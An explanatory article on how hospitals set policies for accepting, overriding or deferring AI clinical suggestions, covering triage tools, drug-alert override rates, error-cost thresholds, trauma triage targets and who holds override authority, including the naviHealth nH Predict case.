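# Institutional policies on when clinicians accept, override or defer AI suggestions

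## The three responses and the three institutional stances

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient as they make a decision. Older forms apply fixed rules, for example to warn a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Newer forms use artificial intelligence (AI) models, trained on the records of past patients, to estimate a risk, rank treatments or write out a likely diagnosis. The advice usually does not bind the clinician, who can accept it, override it or put off the decision. An institution's policy on these responses covers what staff should do when they doubt the AI, who may disagree with it, how the screen presents the choice and what the institution counts afterwards.

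### One triage decision

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, that three emergency departments in one US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. The tool uses information that triage nurses already record: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From this it estimates the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. Software then converts these probabilities into a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a cut-off, the level is 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it is 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the level within seconds, with a short explanation in ordinary language, and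 can assign a different level.

Staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 first, and they often send patients at levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area. Patients at level 3 tend to wait longest.

If the tool recommends level 3 for a woman with a fever and the nurse assigns level 3, the nurse has *accepted* the suggestion. Acceptance means acting as the AI suggested, not just clicking a button. For example, *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, a plan for testing an overdose-prevention alert, includes a separate count of orders that doctors delete after clicking "Accept".

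If the nurse decides against the suggestion, she has *overridden* it, and the direction matters. She might think the woman looks confused and assign level 2, which is an upward override because she chose more urgent care than the AI suggested, even though the number is lower. Or she might judge the fever trivial and assign level 4, which is a downward override.

A downward override seems to have gone wrong at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*. A nurse there disagreed with a triage tool about how ill a patient was, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The hospital's emergency director told the story to explain how sceptical nurses came to accept the tool. It is a single anecdote, with no matching account of a nurse who overrode the tool and was right.

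The nurse's remaining choice is to *defer* the decision until she has taken the temperature again or a physician has looked at the patient. Deferrals are easily recorded as overrides. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which examined a blood pressure alert, the most common "override" reason was that the doctor would repeat the measurement. Deferring also keeps the woman with the fever waiting in the emergency department while the nurse finds out more.

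"Defer" can mean to postpone, but to defer *to* someone is to give way to them, so "the nurse deferred to the AI" means that she accepted its suggestion. Research papers mix the two senses, sometimes within a few pages. A policy that tells staff to "defer when uncertain" could therefore lead them to accept suggestions they are unsure about, when its writers wanted them to wait. It is safer to use "defer" only for postponing and "accept" for giving way.

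### Partial acceptance

*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) calls accept, override and defer a "minimal but sufficient" set of mutually exclusive responses. This is nearly true for a triage level, because the suggestion is a single number. It is false for treatment advice, which usually has several parts that a clinician may respond to differently.

The best evidence comes from intensive care. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in cases drawn from real hospital records. Each clinician handled four cases, one without AI and three with it. The AI recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers picked moments when the AI's advice differed from what most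 doctors had done, to give participants something to disagree with.

The clinicians responded in four ways. Seven *ignored* the AI, which changed none of their 21 decisions, though it sometimes raised or lowered their confidence. Three *considered* it, accepting the whole recommendation when they felt unsure and dismissing it when they did not. Two *relied* on it, following at least some part of the advice every time. The largest group, twelve clinicians, *negotiated*, choosing which parts of the recommendation to follow. One was ready to start the vasopressor as advised, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another had already decided to give fluids and was glad to let the AI set the amount.

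The researchers judged that the AI had no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions. The clinician moved entirely to the AI's position in 12 and partway in the other 15, so partial acceptance was slightly more common than full acceptance. The categories also overlap. One doctor agreed with a recommendation to change both treatments but would have started with fluids, adding the vasopressor only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. The doctor accepted one half of the recommendation and deferred the other, which a form with three boxes cannot record.

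These proportions should not be applied to a working ward, because the clinicians all came from one hospital system, worked over video, and saw cases built around disagreement. But counting simple agreement can overstate acceptance on a ward too. In the study, clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when its advice was on screen. They matched what it would have advised 33% of the time without seeing it, so most of the agreement was coincidence.

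### Safety, parsimony and deferral

An institution's stance is its standing preference about which error to avoid when the AI and the clinician disagree or are both unsure. The three common stances take their names from Cenacchi and colleagues, who assigned them to simulated psychologists. Under a *safety* stance, staff escalate when in doubt. Under a *parsimony* stance, they escalate only on strong evidence. Under a *deferral* stance, they seek more information or a second opinion before deciding whether to escalate.

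It is tempting to read these as attitudes to the AI, with safety meaning "trust it" or perhaps "distrust it". They are neither. The same stance calls for acceptance in one case and an override in another, depending on whether the AI or the nurse is the more worried of the two:

| Stance | AI rates the patient more urgent than the nurse does | AI rates the patient less urgent than the nurse does |
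|---|---|---|
| Safety | Accept | Override upward |
| Parsimony | Override downward, unless the evidence for urgency is strong | Accept, unless the evidence for urgency is strong |
| Deferral | Recheck or ask a colleague | Recheck or ask a colleague |

An instruction such as "follow the AI unless you have good reason not to" is not a stance, because it leaves the choice to whoever set the AI's cut-offs. The deferral stance is also incomplete, because the new information may not settle the matter, and someone then still has to choose between accepting and overriding the AI's suggestion.

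### Where a stance lives

The obvious place to look for an institution's stance is a written rule, such as the treatment guidelines for sepsis. These put fluids first and add vasopressors, a more intensive treatment, only if blood pressure does not recover. Eight of the clinicians whom Sivaraman and colleagues observed expected the AI to follow the guidelines, and one rejected its advice because of them, saying "We never jump straight to vasopressors". We cannot tell from the study whether that was right. Some evidence favours giving vasopressors earlier, and the guidelines leave room for variation.

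A stance can also be built into software, where it is harder to see. The cut-off between level 2 and level 3 is a judgement, expressed as a probability, about how much risk justifies rushing. If accepting a suggestion takes one click and overriding it takes a click and a justification, the design encourages clinicians to accept the AI's suggestions, and with them the judgements in its cut-offs. After the three US emergency departments introduced their triage tool, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the diagnostics company Danaher, compared periods before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed. Still, a shift of that size means the departments changed how they handle doubtful patients, whether or not they wrote the change into a policy.

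Wards also have habits that predate the AI. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites large US data in which 28.9% of emergency patients were triaged as too urgent and only 3.3% as not urgent enough. Part of that gap arises because most patients are not critically ill, so there are more chances to over-triage. The gap also seems to reflect a cautious stance that nurses have learned from training and from each other.

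Problems arise when the software's balance of errors differs from the clinicians' usual one. *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* reviews a test of an AI tool for eye emergencies on the same patients that triage nurses had assessed. The nurses caught 96.4% of the patients who needed urgent care, and the tool caught 94.5%. Of the patients who did not need urgent care, the nurses correctly identified 25.1% and the tool 42.4%. The nurses therefore sent more non-urgent patients down the urgent route but missed somewhat fewer real emergencies. Neither is simply better, but a clinic that told its nurses to accept the tool's advice would have moved from a strong safety stance to a weaker one, probably without realizing it.

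### Drug-safety alerts and the override rate

Hospitals were arguing about overrides long before AI triage. From the 1990s onwards, they moved prescribing onto computers, and the new systems produced warnings about overdoses, allergies, duplicate orders and drug interactions. Around 2003, doctors at the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam began complaining to the project leader for electronic prescribing that the system generated too many useless alerts. They admitted that they often confirmed their orders without reading the alerts. She recounts this in her thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009).

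The 2006 review *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Later work has found similar rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates of 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%.

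Because of numbers like these, the override rate became the usual measure of whether an alert works. It is easy to calculate from a log of clicks, but judging whether the overrides were right requires someone to read the charts. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that the override rate was among the most common measures, while only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

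Researchers who read the charts found that overrides were often appropriate. The patient may have taken the drug before without harm, there may be no reasonable alternative, or the allergy record may be wrong. In one early study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. Van der Sijs concluded that only unjustified overriding is a problem, and added that cancelling a sound order because of an alert can itself be a medication error. Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, with allergy alerts generally toward the top of that range and alerts about kidney function often toward the bottom.

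An override rate alone cannot distinguish sound judgement from reflex. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 drug-allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug. Yet the rate was 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors at the hospital said they expect such alerts and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option.

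### When the adviser is a model

A doctor can check a fixed rule. The allergy warning appears because the chart lists a reaction to a related drug, and the doctor can see at once whether that matters for this patient. A predictive model has no such rule to check. Its explanation usually shows which inputs moved the estimate most, but not whether they should have. In the sepsis study, adding such explanations to a recommendation raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it. One doctor, who had expected the advice to depend on the pressure in a central vein, found a kidney measurement in the explanation instead and spent extra effort guessing why.

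The clinician may also have information that the model lacks. Eleven of the 24 participants said they would want to examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see how the circulation responded to more fluid. For them, disagreement with the AI was a reason to defer the decision, which was sensible because the examination would provide better evidence than the clinician or the model already had.

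AI suggestions also differ from drug alerts in their timing. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, while an AI suggestion can arrive before the clinician has formed a view. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the result as a shift from decision-maker to reviewer. People review automated work badly, particularly when it is seldom wrong, because their attention drifts. With drug alerts, the main worry was under-reliance, where doctors overrode correct warnings. AI advice adds a serious risk of over-reliance, where clinicians accept wrong suggestions. A falling override rate may therefore mean either that the advice has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

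Language models make partial acceptance routine because they produce free text, which a clinician can edit as easily as approve. They also differ from one another in ways that a rule table does not show. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o gave children the same urgency level as physicians did in 76.1% of cases and Grok 3 in 47.0%, while nurses did so in 53.1%. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between two products doing the same job is a more lasting concern. A hospital that changes supplier or installs an update may change its stance without knowing it.

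## Choosing a stance from the costs of each error

An institution can choose its stance by deciding how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose a clinician can either escalate, giving the patient more urgent or intensive care, or hold back. Holding back from a patient who turns out to be ill is a missed case, and escalating a patient who turns out not to be ill is a needless escalation. Let M be the loss from a missed case and F the loss from a needless escalation, both measured in the same unit, which can be money, days of healthy life or an arbitrary point.

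### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. Over many similar patients, holding back costs an average of pM each, because a share p of them are ill. Escalating costs an average of (1 − p)F, because the rest are not. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F/(M + F).

The cut-off depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a needless escalation. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(9 + 1), or 0.10, and if it is three times as bad, the cut-off is 0.25.

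The US physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this threshold in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a person who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating a person who does not. Replacing B with M and H with F makes the two formulas the same. M therefore includes only the harm from the illness that escalation would prevent, so it is near zero for an illness that no treatment can change, however grave.

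Staff who find it hard to put a value on a missed case can instead decide how many needless escalations they would accept to catch one more ill patient. Of ten patients exactly at a cut-off of 0.10, one is ill and nine are not, so an answer of nine corresponds to that cut-off. Conversely, setting an AI to escalate at 0.15 means accepting about 5.7 needless escalations for each extra case caught, even if nobody chose that ratio.

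The formula assumes that p is the probability of a disease, but many AI tools predict an outcome instead. The triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe, for example, estimates the chance of intensive care or death. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that using the formula with such a prediction counts the outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the cost. Under their alternative, which assumes the patient has the disease, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of the bad outcome exceeds the risk of harm from treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. If treatment harms 2 patients in 100 and prevents half of the bad outcomes, the threshold is 4%. It rises to 8% for a patient who minds the harm twice as much as the bad outcome.

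According to the same paper, doctors have rarely used the formula, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. If a hospital calculates a cut-off, some of its staff will probably find the number strange.

### When a second opinion pays

A third option is to defer the decision and get a second opinion, which adds a loss of d in time and delay. If we assume for now that the second opinion is always right, no error follows, so the loss is d whether or not the patient is ill. Deferring then has the lowest expected loss when both pM and (1 − p)F exceed d, which means when p lies between d/M and 1 − d/F.

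In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile when the probability falls between the two.

With M = 9, F = 1 and d = 0.3, the band runs from 0.03 to 0.70. With M = 3, it runs from 0.10 to 0.70. As d rises, the band shrinks from both ends, and it disappears when d reaches MF/(M + F), which is 0.9 when M = 9 and 0.75 when M = 3.

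Real colleagues make mistakes, and each mistake adds to the cost of deferring. Suppose the second opinion catches only a share s of ill patients and correctly clears only a share c of the others. Deferring now costs

d + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − c)F.

If both shares are 85%, the band for M = 9 narrows to between 0.06 and 0.25, and the band for M = 3 to between 0.17 and 0.42. The top of the band falls furthest where a missed case is very harmful, because a colleague's wrong reassurance does the most damage there. A patient with an even chance of a dangerous illness should go straight to urgent care, because asking a fallible colleague mostly adds a risk that the colleague will talk the clinician out of the right decision.

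### One thousand patients

This example has 1,000 patients in four groups. The AI escalates any patient whose probability of illness is above 0.15. The clinicians see the same probabilities and believe them, so they disagree with the AI only when their institution's cut-off differs from the AI's. The safety stance uses M = 9 and a cut-off of 0.10, and the parsimony stance uses M = 3 and a cut-off of 0.25.

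| Patients | Probability of illness | Number ill | AI's suggestion | Safety stance | Parsimony stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.02 | 14 | Hold back | Accept | Accept |
| 100 | 0.12 | 12 | Hold back | Override upward | Accept |
| 100 | 0.20 | 20 | Escalate | Accept | Override downward |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 | Escalate | Accept | Accept |

Both stances produce 900 acceptances and 100 overrides. A manager who looked only at the override rate would think that the two hospitals behaved alike, although one misses 14 ill patients and the other misses 46:

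| Policy | Missed cases | Needless escalations | Total cost if M = 9 | Total cost if M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the AI | 26 | 130 | 364 | 208 |
| Safety stance | 14 | 218 | 344 | 260 |
| Parsimony stance | 46 | 50 | 464 | 188 |
| Defer where it pays, with a perfect second opinion (d = 0.3) | 14 | 0 | 216 | 132 |

Each stance is better than the other only under its own set of costs. Under both sets, clinicians defer the same 300 patients, everyone except the 700 at low risk. The deferral row includes 90 points for these patients' second opinions.

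Most of deferral's advantage depends on the assumption that the colleague is always right. With a colleague who is right 85% of the time, clinicians should defer 200 patients under the safety costs and 100 under the parsimony costs. The saving over the stance without deferral drops from 128 points to about 40 in the safety case, and from 56 to 9 in the parsimony case. Clinicians should also defer 200 and 100 patients if the second opinion is perfect but costs 0.55 instead of 0.3, as it might on a busy night.

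*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, a study by researchers in Hong Kong, assigns penalty points to triage errors. It gives 5 points for sending a patient with a life-threatening course to the non-urgent queue, 2 points for sending a patient who needs hospital treatment there, and 1 point for rating a patient with a minor problem as urgent. The study compared nurses, a language model working alone, and the same model with access to guidelines and past cases. No 5-point errors occurred. Across 226 patients, the nurses made 13 of the 2-point errors and 18 of the 1-point errors, for a total of 44 points. The model alone made 8 and 30, respectively, for a total of 46 points.

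By that score the nurses did slightly better. If the 2-point error had counted for 3 points, the model would have come out ahead, with 54 points to the nurses' 57. The model with access to guidelines and past cases made 6 and 19 errors, so it beat the model alone however the errors are weighted, and beat the nurses as long as a missed patient is treated as at least as bad as a needless escalation. Changing a cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better information can reduce both.

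### Two cut-offs and one override rate

If the supplier lowers the AI's cut-off from 0.15 to 0.10, the AI will also suggest escalation for the 100 patients at 0.12, as the safety hospital already wanted. Overrides there would fall from 100 to none. At the parsimony hospital they would double to 200, because staff would reject the AI's advice for the patients at 0.12 as well as those at 0.20.

No patient at either hospital receives different care. The safety hospital still misses 14 cases and the parsimony hospital still misses 46. An override rate therefore partly measures the gap between the AI's cut-off and the institution's, and a sudden rise may mean only that one of them has changed.

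The remaining overrides come from clinicians who, unlike those in the example, have information that the AI lacks. An institution should want these overrides. The simplest way to separate them from the others is to set the AI's cut-off to match the institution's own, so that staff override because they have different information, not different priorities. If the supplier does not disclose the cut-off, the hospital can estimate it from how often illness turns up among patients whom the AI only just escalates.

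### Counting caution twice

A developer can make an AI cautious by lowering its cut-off or by training the model as if each missed case were nine missed cases. The second method inflates the probabilities themselves. It multiplies the odds of illness by about nine, so the screen shows about 0.16 for a patient whose true probability is 0.02.

If the hospital has separately told staff to escalate above 0.10, they will escalate that patient and the other 699 in her group, so all 1,000 patients become urgent. The department misses nobody, but it makes 904 needless escalations, and at M = 9 the total cost rises from 344 to 904. Because the factor of 9 has been counted twice, staff are in effect escalating at a true probability of 0.012. That would be right only if a missed case were 81 times as bad as a needless escalation, a ratio nobody chose.

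A policy can have a milder version of this fault even when the AI's probabilities are accurate. An instruction to "round up when in doubt" adds caution to any already built into the cut-off. So does a rule that clinicians accept only advice more cautious than their own judgment, an approach so far tried in simulation.

The remedy is to keep the probabilities accurate and to be cautious only when setting the cut-off. A hospital can test the probabilities by checking whether about 10% of the patients the AI rates at 10% turn out to be ill. Gulickx, Lokerman and colleagues (2026) similarly checked a Dutch model for ambulance crews and found that its predictions matched the observed risks well (*Development and external validation of a novel prediction model for the TraumaTriage App*). Each region can then choose its own cut-off for the same model.

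### Trauma triage as a stance with numbers

Trauma care has long had numerical limits on both errors. Ambulance crews decide whether to take an injured person to a specialized trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. Under-triage is the share of seriously injured people who are taken to an ordinary hospital, and over-triage is the share of people with lesser injuries who are taken to a trauma centre.

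*National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the US targets as at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. This is a safety stance. According to the guideline, trauma systems accept more over-triage to avoid deaths. In one large study, seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they went to a top-level trauma centre. The Dutch limit on under-triage is 10%.

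In 2014 the American College of Surgeons lowered its recommended ceiling for over-triage from 30–50% to 25–35%, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*. Yet *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems*, from 2025, still cites 50% as the benchmark.

Trauma systems generally stay within the over-triage limit but far exceed the under-triage limit. A systematic review that Newgard and colleagues cite found over-triage of 12% to 31% and under-triage of 14% to 34%. Gulickx and colleagues write that no inclusive trauma system, in which every hospital has a role, has met either the US or the Dutch limit on under-triage. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) found that 63.5% of 37,174 severely injured adults in Ontario went first to a hospital that was not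 a trauma centre.

The written policy is a safety stance, but the results look more like parsimony. Crews' decisions do not explain all of the results, because some patients in Ontario lived far from a trauma centre and some probably made their own way to hospital. But most of these systems had room to over-triage more patients.

One reason may be the number of needless transfers it causes. When Gulickx and colleagues tested their model on 29,737 patients, 920 of whom were severely injured, it missed 14.8% of the severe injuries at 35% over-triage and 8.7% at 50%. Moving from the stricter setting to the looser one would catch about 56 more severely injured patients and needlessly send about 4,300 more people to a higher-level centre, or 77 for each extra patient caught. A region that prefers the looser setting treats a missed severe injury as at least 77 times as bad as a needless journey.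 That may be the right judgement, but few people would infer it from the phrase "50% over-triage".

The looser setting meets the Dutch limit on under-triage but not the US one. No cut-off for this model meets both US limits, so a service that adopted them would also have to state which one it would relax.

In practice, an earlier version of the same app fell far short of its model's potential. In its development data, that version missed 11.2% of severe injuries at 50% over-triage. *Accuracy of Prehospital Triage of Adult Patients With Traumatic Injuries Following Implementation* reports that when crews used it, under-triage fell from 31.8% to 26.8% while over-triage stayed near 20%, far below the 50% that the 11.2% figure assumed.

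An institution can also judge a single rule by deciding how many needless escalations are as bad as one missed case. The Swiss study that reported the change in the US limits also examined when a hospital should call out its trauma team. Dropping the rule that covered all occupants of crashed cars and trucks would have avoided 257 needless call-outs and left another 8 severely injured patients without a team, a ratio of about 32 to 1. Tightening the rule on reduced consciousness would have avoided 28 call-outs and left another 9 patients without a team, about 3 to 1. A hospital that considers one missed case as bad as nine needless call-outs should drop the vehicle rule and keep the consciousness rule unchanged. If it considers one missed case as bad as 77 needless call-outs, it should keep both rules unchanged.

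Percentages like these are easy to misread because authors divide by different totals. In Ontario, only 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went to a trauma centre, but they made up 52.9% of the patients who arrived there directly, because minor injuries are much more common than severe ones. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury Severity Prediction model* calculated under-triage from Swedish and Norwegian registries in two ways. The rate was 39% to 58% under the American College of Surgeons' definitions, and 15% to 20% under definitions based on whether the hospital called out its trauma team. An institution that adopts a limit on such a rate therefore also has to adopt the definition used to calculate it.

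Setting a written limit also does not ensure that staff will keep to it. When Ontario introduced new triage guidelines in 2015, the under-triage rate immediately fell by about 15% of its previous level, then rose by 2.4% a year. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that crews drifted back to their old habits as the training receded, but they had no ambulance records to check this. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to review their over-triage and under-triage rates when they call out trauma teams, but that requirement includes no numerical limit. The College released a new edition in October 2026, which takes effect in October 2027.

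### What each stance costs

The case for a safety stance is strongest when the illness is dangerous, treatment works and delay does harm, as with severe injury. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites a study by Tignanelli and colleagues of patients who met the US criteria for a full trauma team. Of those who did not get one, 30% died, compared with 21% of those who did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a reliable measure of the team's effect.

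Much of the harm from a safety stance falls on other patients. At the hospital in the Hong Kong study, urgent patients waited about 32 minutes and non-urgent patients about 240. Each person whom staff needlessly rate as urgent joins the shorter queue and lengthens the wait for others in it. In the 1,000-patient example, 73% of the patients whom the safety hospital escalates are not ill, compared with 50% at the parsimony hospital. Needless trauma team call-outs cause the same problem, particularly at night, when few staff are available and a call-out takes them away from other patients.

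Crowding therefore increases F. If a full department triples the cost of a needless escalation while M stays at 9, the cut-off rises from 0.10 to 3/(9 + 3), or 0.25. Parsimony is now the hospital's best policy, even though its values have not changed. An institution can set a second cut-off for crowded periods in advance, which is safer than leaving tired staff to improvise one.

Escalation can also harm the patient. Scans can expose patients to radiation and reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to further procedures. Drugs that prevent blood clots can cause serious bleeding, so a doctor who treats every suspected clot will injure some people who never had one. Parsimony makes sense where escalation carries such risks, or where the illness is mild or will become obvious while treatment can still work.

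Parsimony leads to missed illness, which may fall mostly on one group. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in 2023 arrived at hospital without a trauma team to meet them. Of the 38 who died, 36 were over 64, and 37 had been hurt in low-energy falls, which often look minor. A hospital that checks only its overall rate of missed cases could overlook a pattern like this. It is unclear how many of these patients a trauma team would have saved, because studies disagree on whether older people benefit from specialized trauma care as much as younger adults do.

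Deferral suits cases where a good second opinion is available quickly and the patient can safely wait. It takes a colleague's time, and the burden grows with use because later requests in a shift interrupt more urgent work. Using a single cost d for deferral also ignores differences between patients. An hour's wait is a nuisance for a person who is well but may be disastrous for one with sepsis. If delay itself harms ill patients, the cost of deferring rises with the probability of illness, and the upper limit of the deferral band falls.

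The consequences of each error vary more by condition than by hospital. The same emergency department could reasonably take a safety stance on fever in newborns, a parsimony stance on scans for ordinary back pain and a deferral stance on an unclear rash, with a separate cut-off for each.

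## Deciding who may override the AI, and who answers for it

A stance has little effect if the person who sees a problem cannot act on it. A nurse whose hospital tells her to escalate when in doubt cannot do so if only a physician may change the AI's suggestion. Even a nurse who may change it might accept a doubtful suggestion if she expects to be blamed when an override turns out badly. An institution therefore has to decide who may override which suggestions, and who bears the consequences when a clinician's response harms a patient.

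### Who has the final say

When UMass Memorial Health introduced its triage tool, experienced nurses worried that it would make mistakes and that they would be liable for them. TechTarget reports that managers worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local union's bargaining committee to reassure nurses that they would have the final say over patient care and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. The promise covers overrides in either direction. It only partly answers the worry about liability, because a patient's family could still sue a nurse even if the hospital did not discipline her.

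A hospital in Shenzhen divides authority by profession and by type of suggestion. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao et al., 2026) describes the rules, which accompanied a pilot on a 26-bed ward for soft-tissue injuries. Nurses may reject tasks that the AI proposes, such as measuring vital signs or turning a patient, but must consult a physician before overriding a diagnosis or treatment. Physicians may override any suggestion, and the system logs every override.

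The hospital's strictest procedure applies when a language model proposes a "syndrome differentiation", the classification of a patient's pattern of illness that guides treatment in traditional Chinese medicine. Software first checks the proposal against the recorded symptoms and laboratory results and raises an alert if they conflict. A physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then accepts the proposal, modifies it and records a reason, or rejects it and writes a replacement. The procedure therefore has a separate category for partial acceptance, which many systems lack. Accepting a proposal unchanged takes the least work. The published results cover matters such as nurses' walking distance, paperwork and patient satisfaction, but not how often physicians chose each response.

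Some American nurses have described much less freedom. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023), by Lisa Bannon of the Wall Street Journal, describes the experience of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of Beebe's patients for sepsis, but she believed it was wrong. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and he turned out not to have sepsis.

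Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada. The alert appeared as an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure arrived, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it.

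These accounts come from nurses, and reporters hear about wrong alerts more often than about nurses' mistakes. But the accounts show how a suggestion can become an order without anyone deciding that it should. The software in Nevada only raised a flag, but the protocol for that flag called for fluids, and the charge nurse enforced it.

A hospital can require staff to check every alert without requiring them to act on it. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, but a nurse who checks the patient and finds nothing wrong can stop there. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at the hospital, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts are false and that checking them takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams.

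A requirement to consult a physician should also fit the institution's stance. Under a safety stance, a nurse should be able to raise a patient's urgency alone, because a mistake usually means a needless escalation. Lowering the urgency could require a second person. Requiring a physician's approval for both makes raising urgency, which the hospital wants to encourage, as difficult as lowering it. Under a parsimony stance, the hospital might require the extra check for raising urgency instead.

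Direction is not always a good guide, though. Giving Hart's patient fluids was the more active treatment and, in Hart's judgement, the more dangerous one. For treatments, a safer rule would let any nurse who sees a specific danger pause the order and call a physician. The nurse would be deferring, which requires less authority than choosing a different treatment. The rule would also have to name the physician to call, since Hart's patient was lucky that one was within earshot.

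### Targets for agreement

An institution can also discourage overrides by measuring staff on how closely they follow the algorithm. The best-known example comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers manage the public health coverage of many older Americans. After a hospital stay, some patients need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, used an algorithm called nH Predict to forecast the length of these nursing home stays by comparing each patient with similar past patients.

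In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that naviHealth had set its case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's forecast. The company later narrowed the margin to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, including dismissal.

For a 20-day forecast, a margin of 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average over many patients, a case manager could allow one patient a longer stay, but only by shortening someone else's. Either way, the target leaves a case manager almost no room to act on what she might learn from the nursing home, such as that a patient still cannot climb the stairs to her bedroom. The target also makes the algorithm's track record unreliable, because if staff end stays when the algorithm predicts, the forecasts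 will look accurate whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

UnitedHealth responded that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and said it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Even if this is true of the formal procedure, in which a physician signs each denial, the target could still have influenced which cases reached the physician and what recommendations came with them.

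In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days, and his family had to pay for it until he died. The families also allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals against such denials, and they present this figure as the algorithm's error rate.

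The 90% figure cannot support that conclusion because, according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, successful appeals account for about 2 in every 1,000 denials, and nobody has reviewed most of the rest. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. The low appeal rate does not show that the other denials were sound either, because many of these patients are old, ill and short of time.

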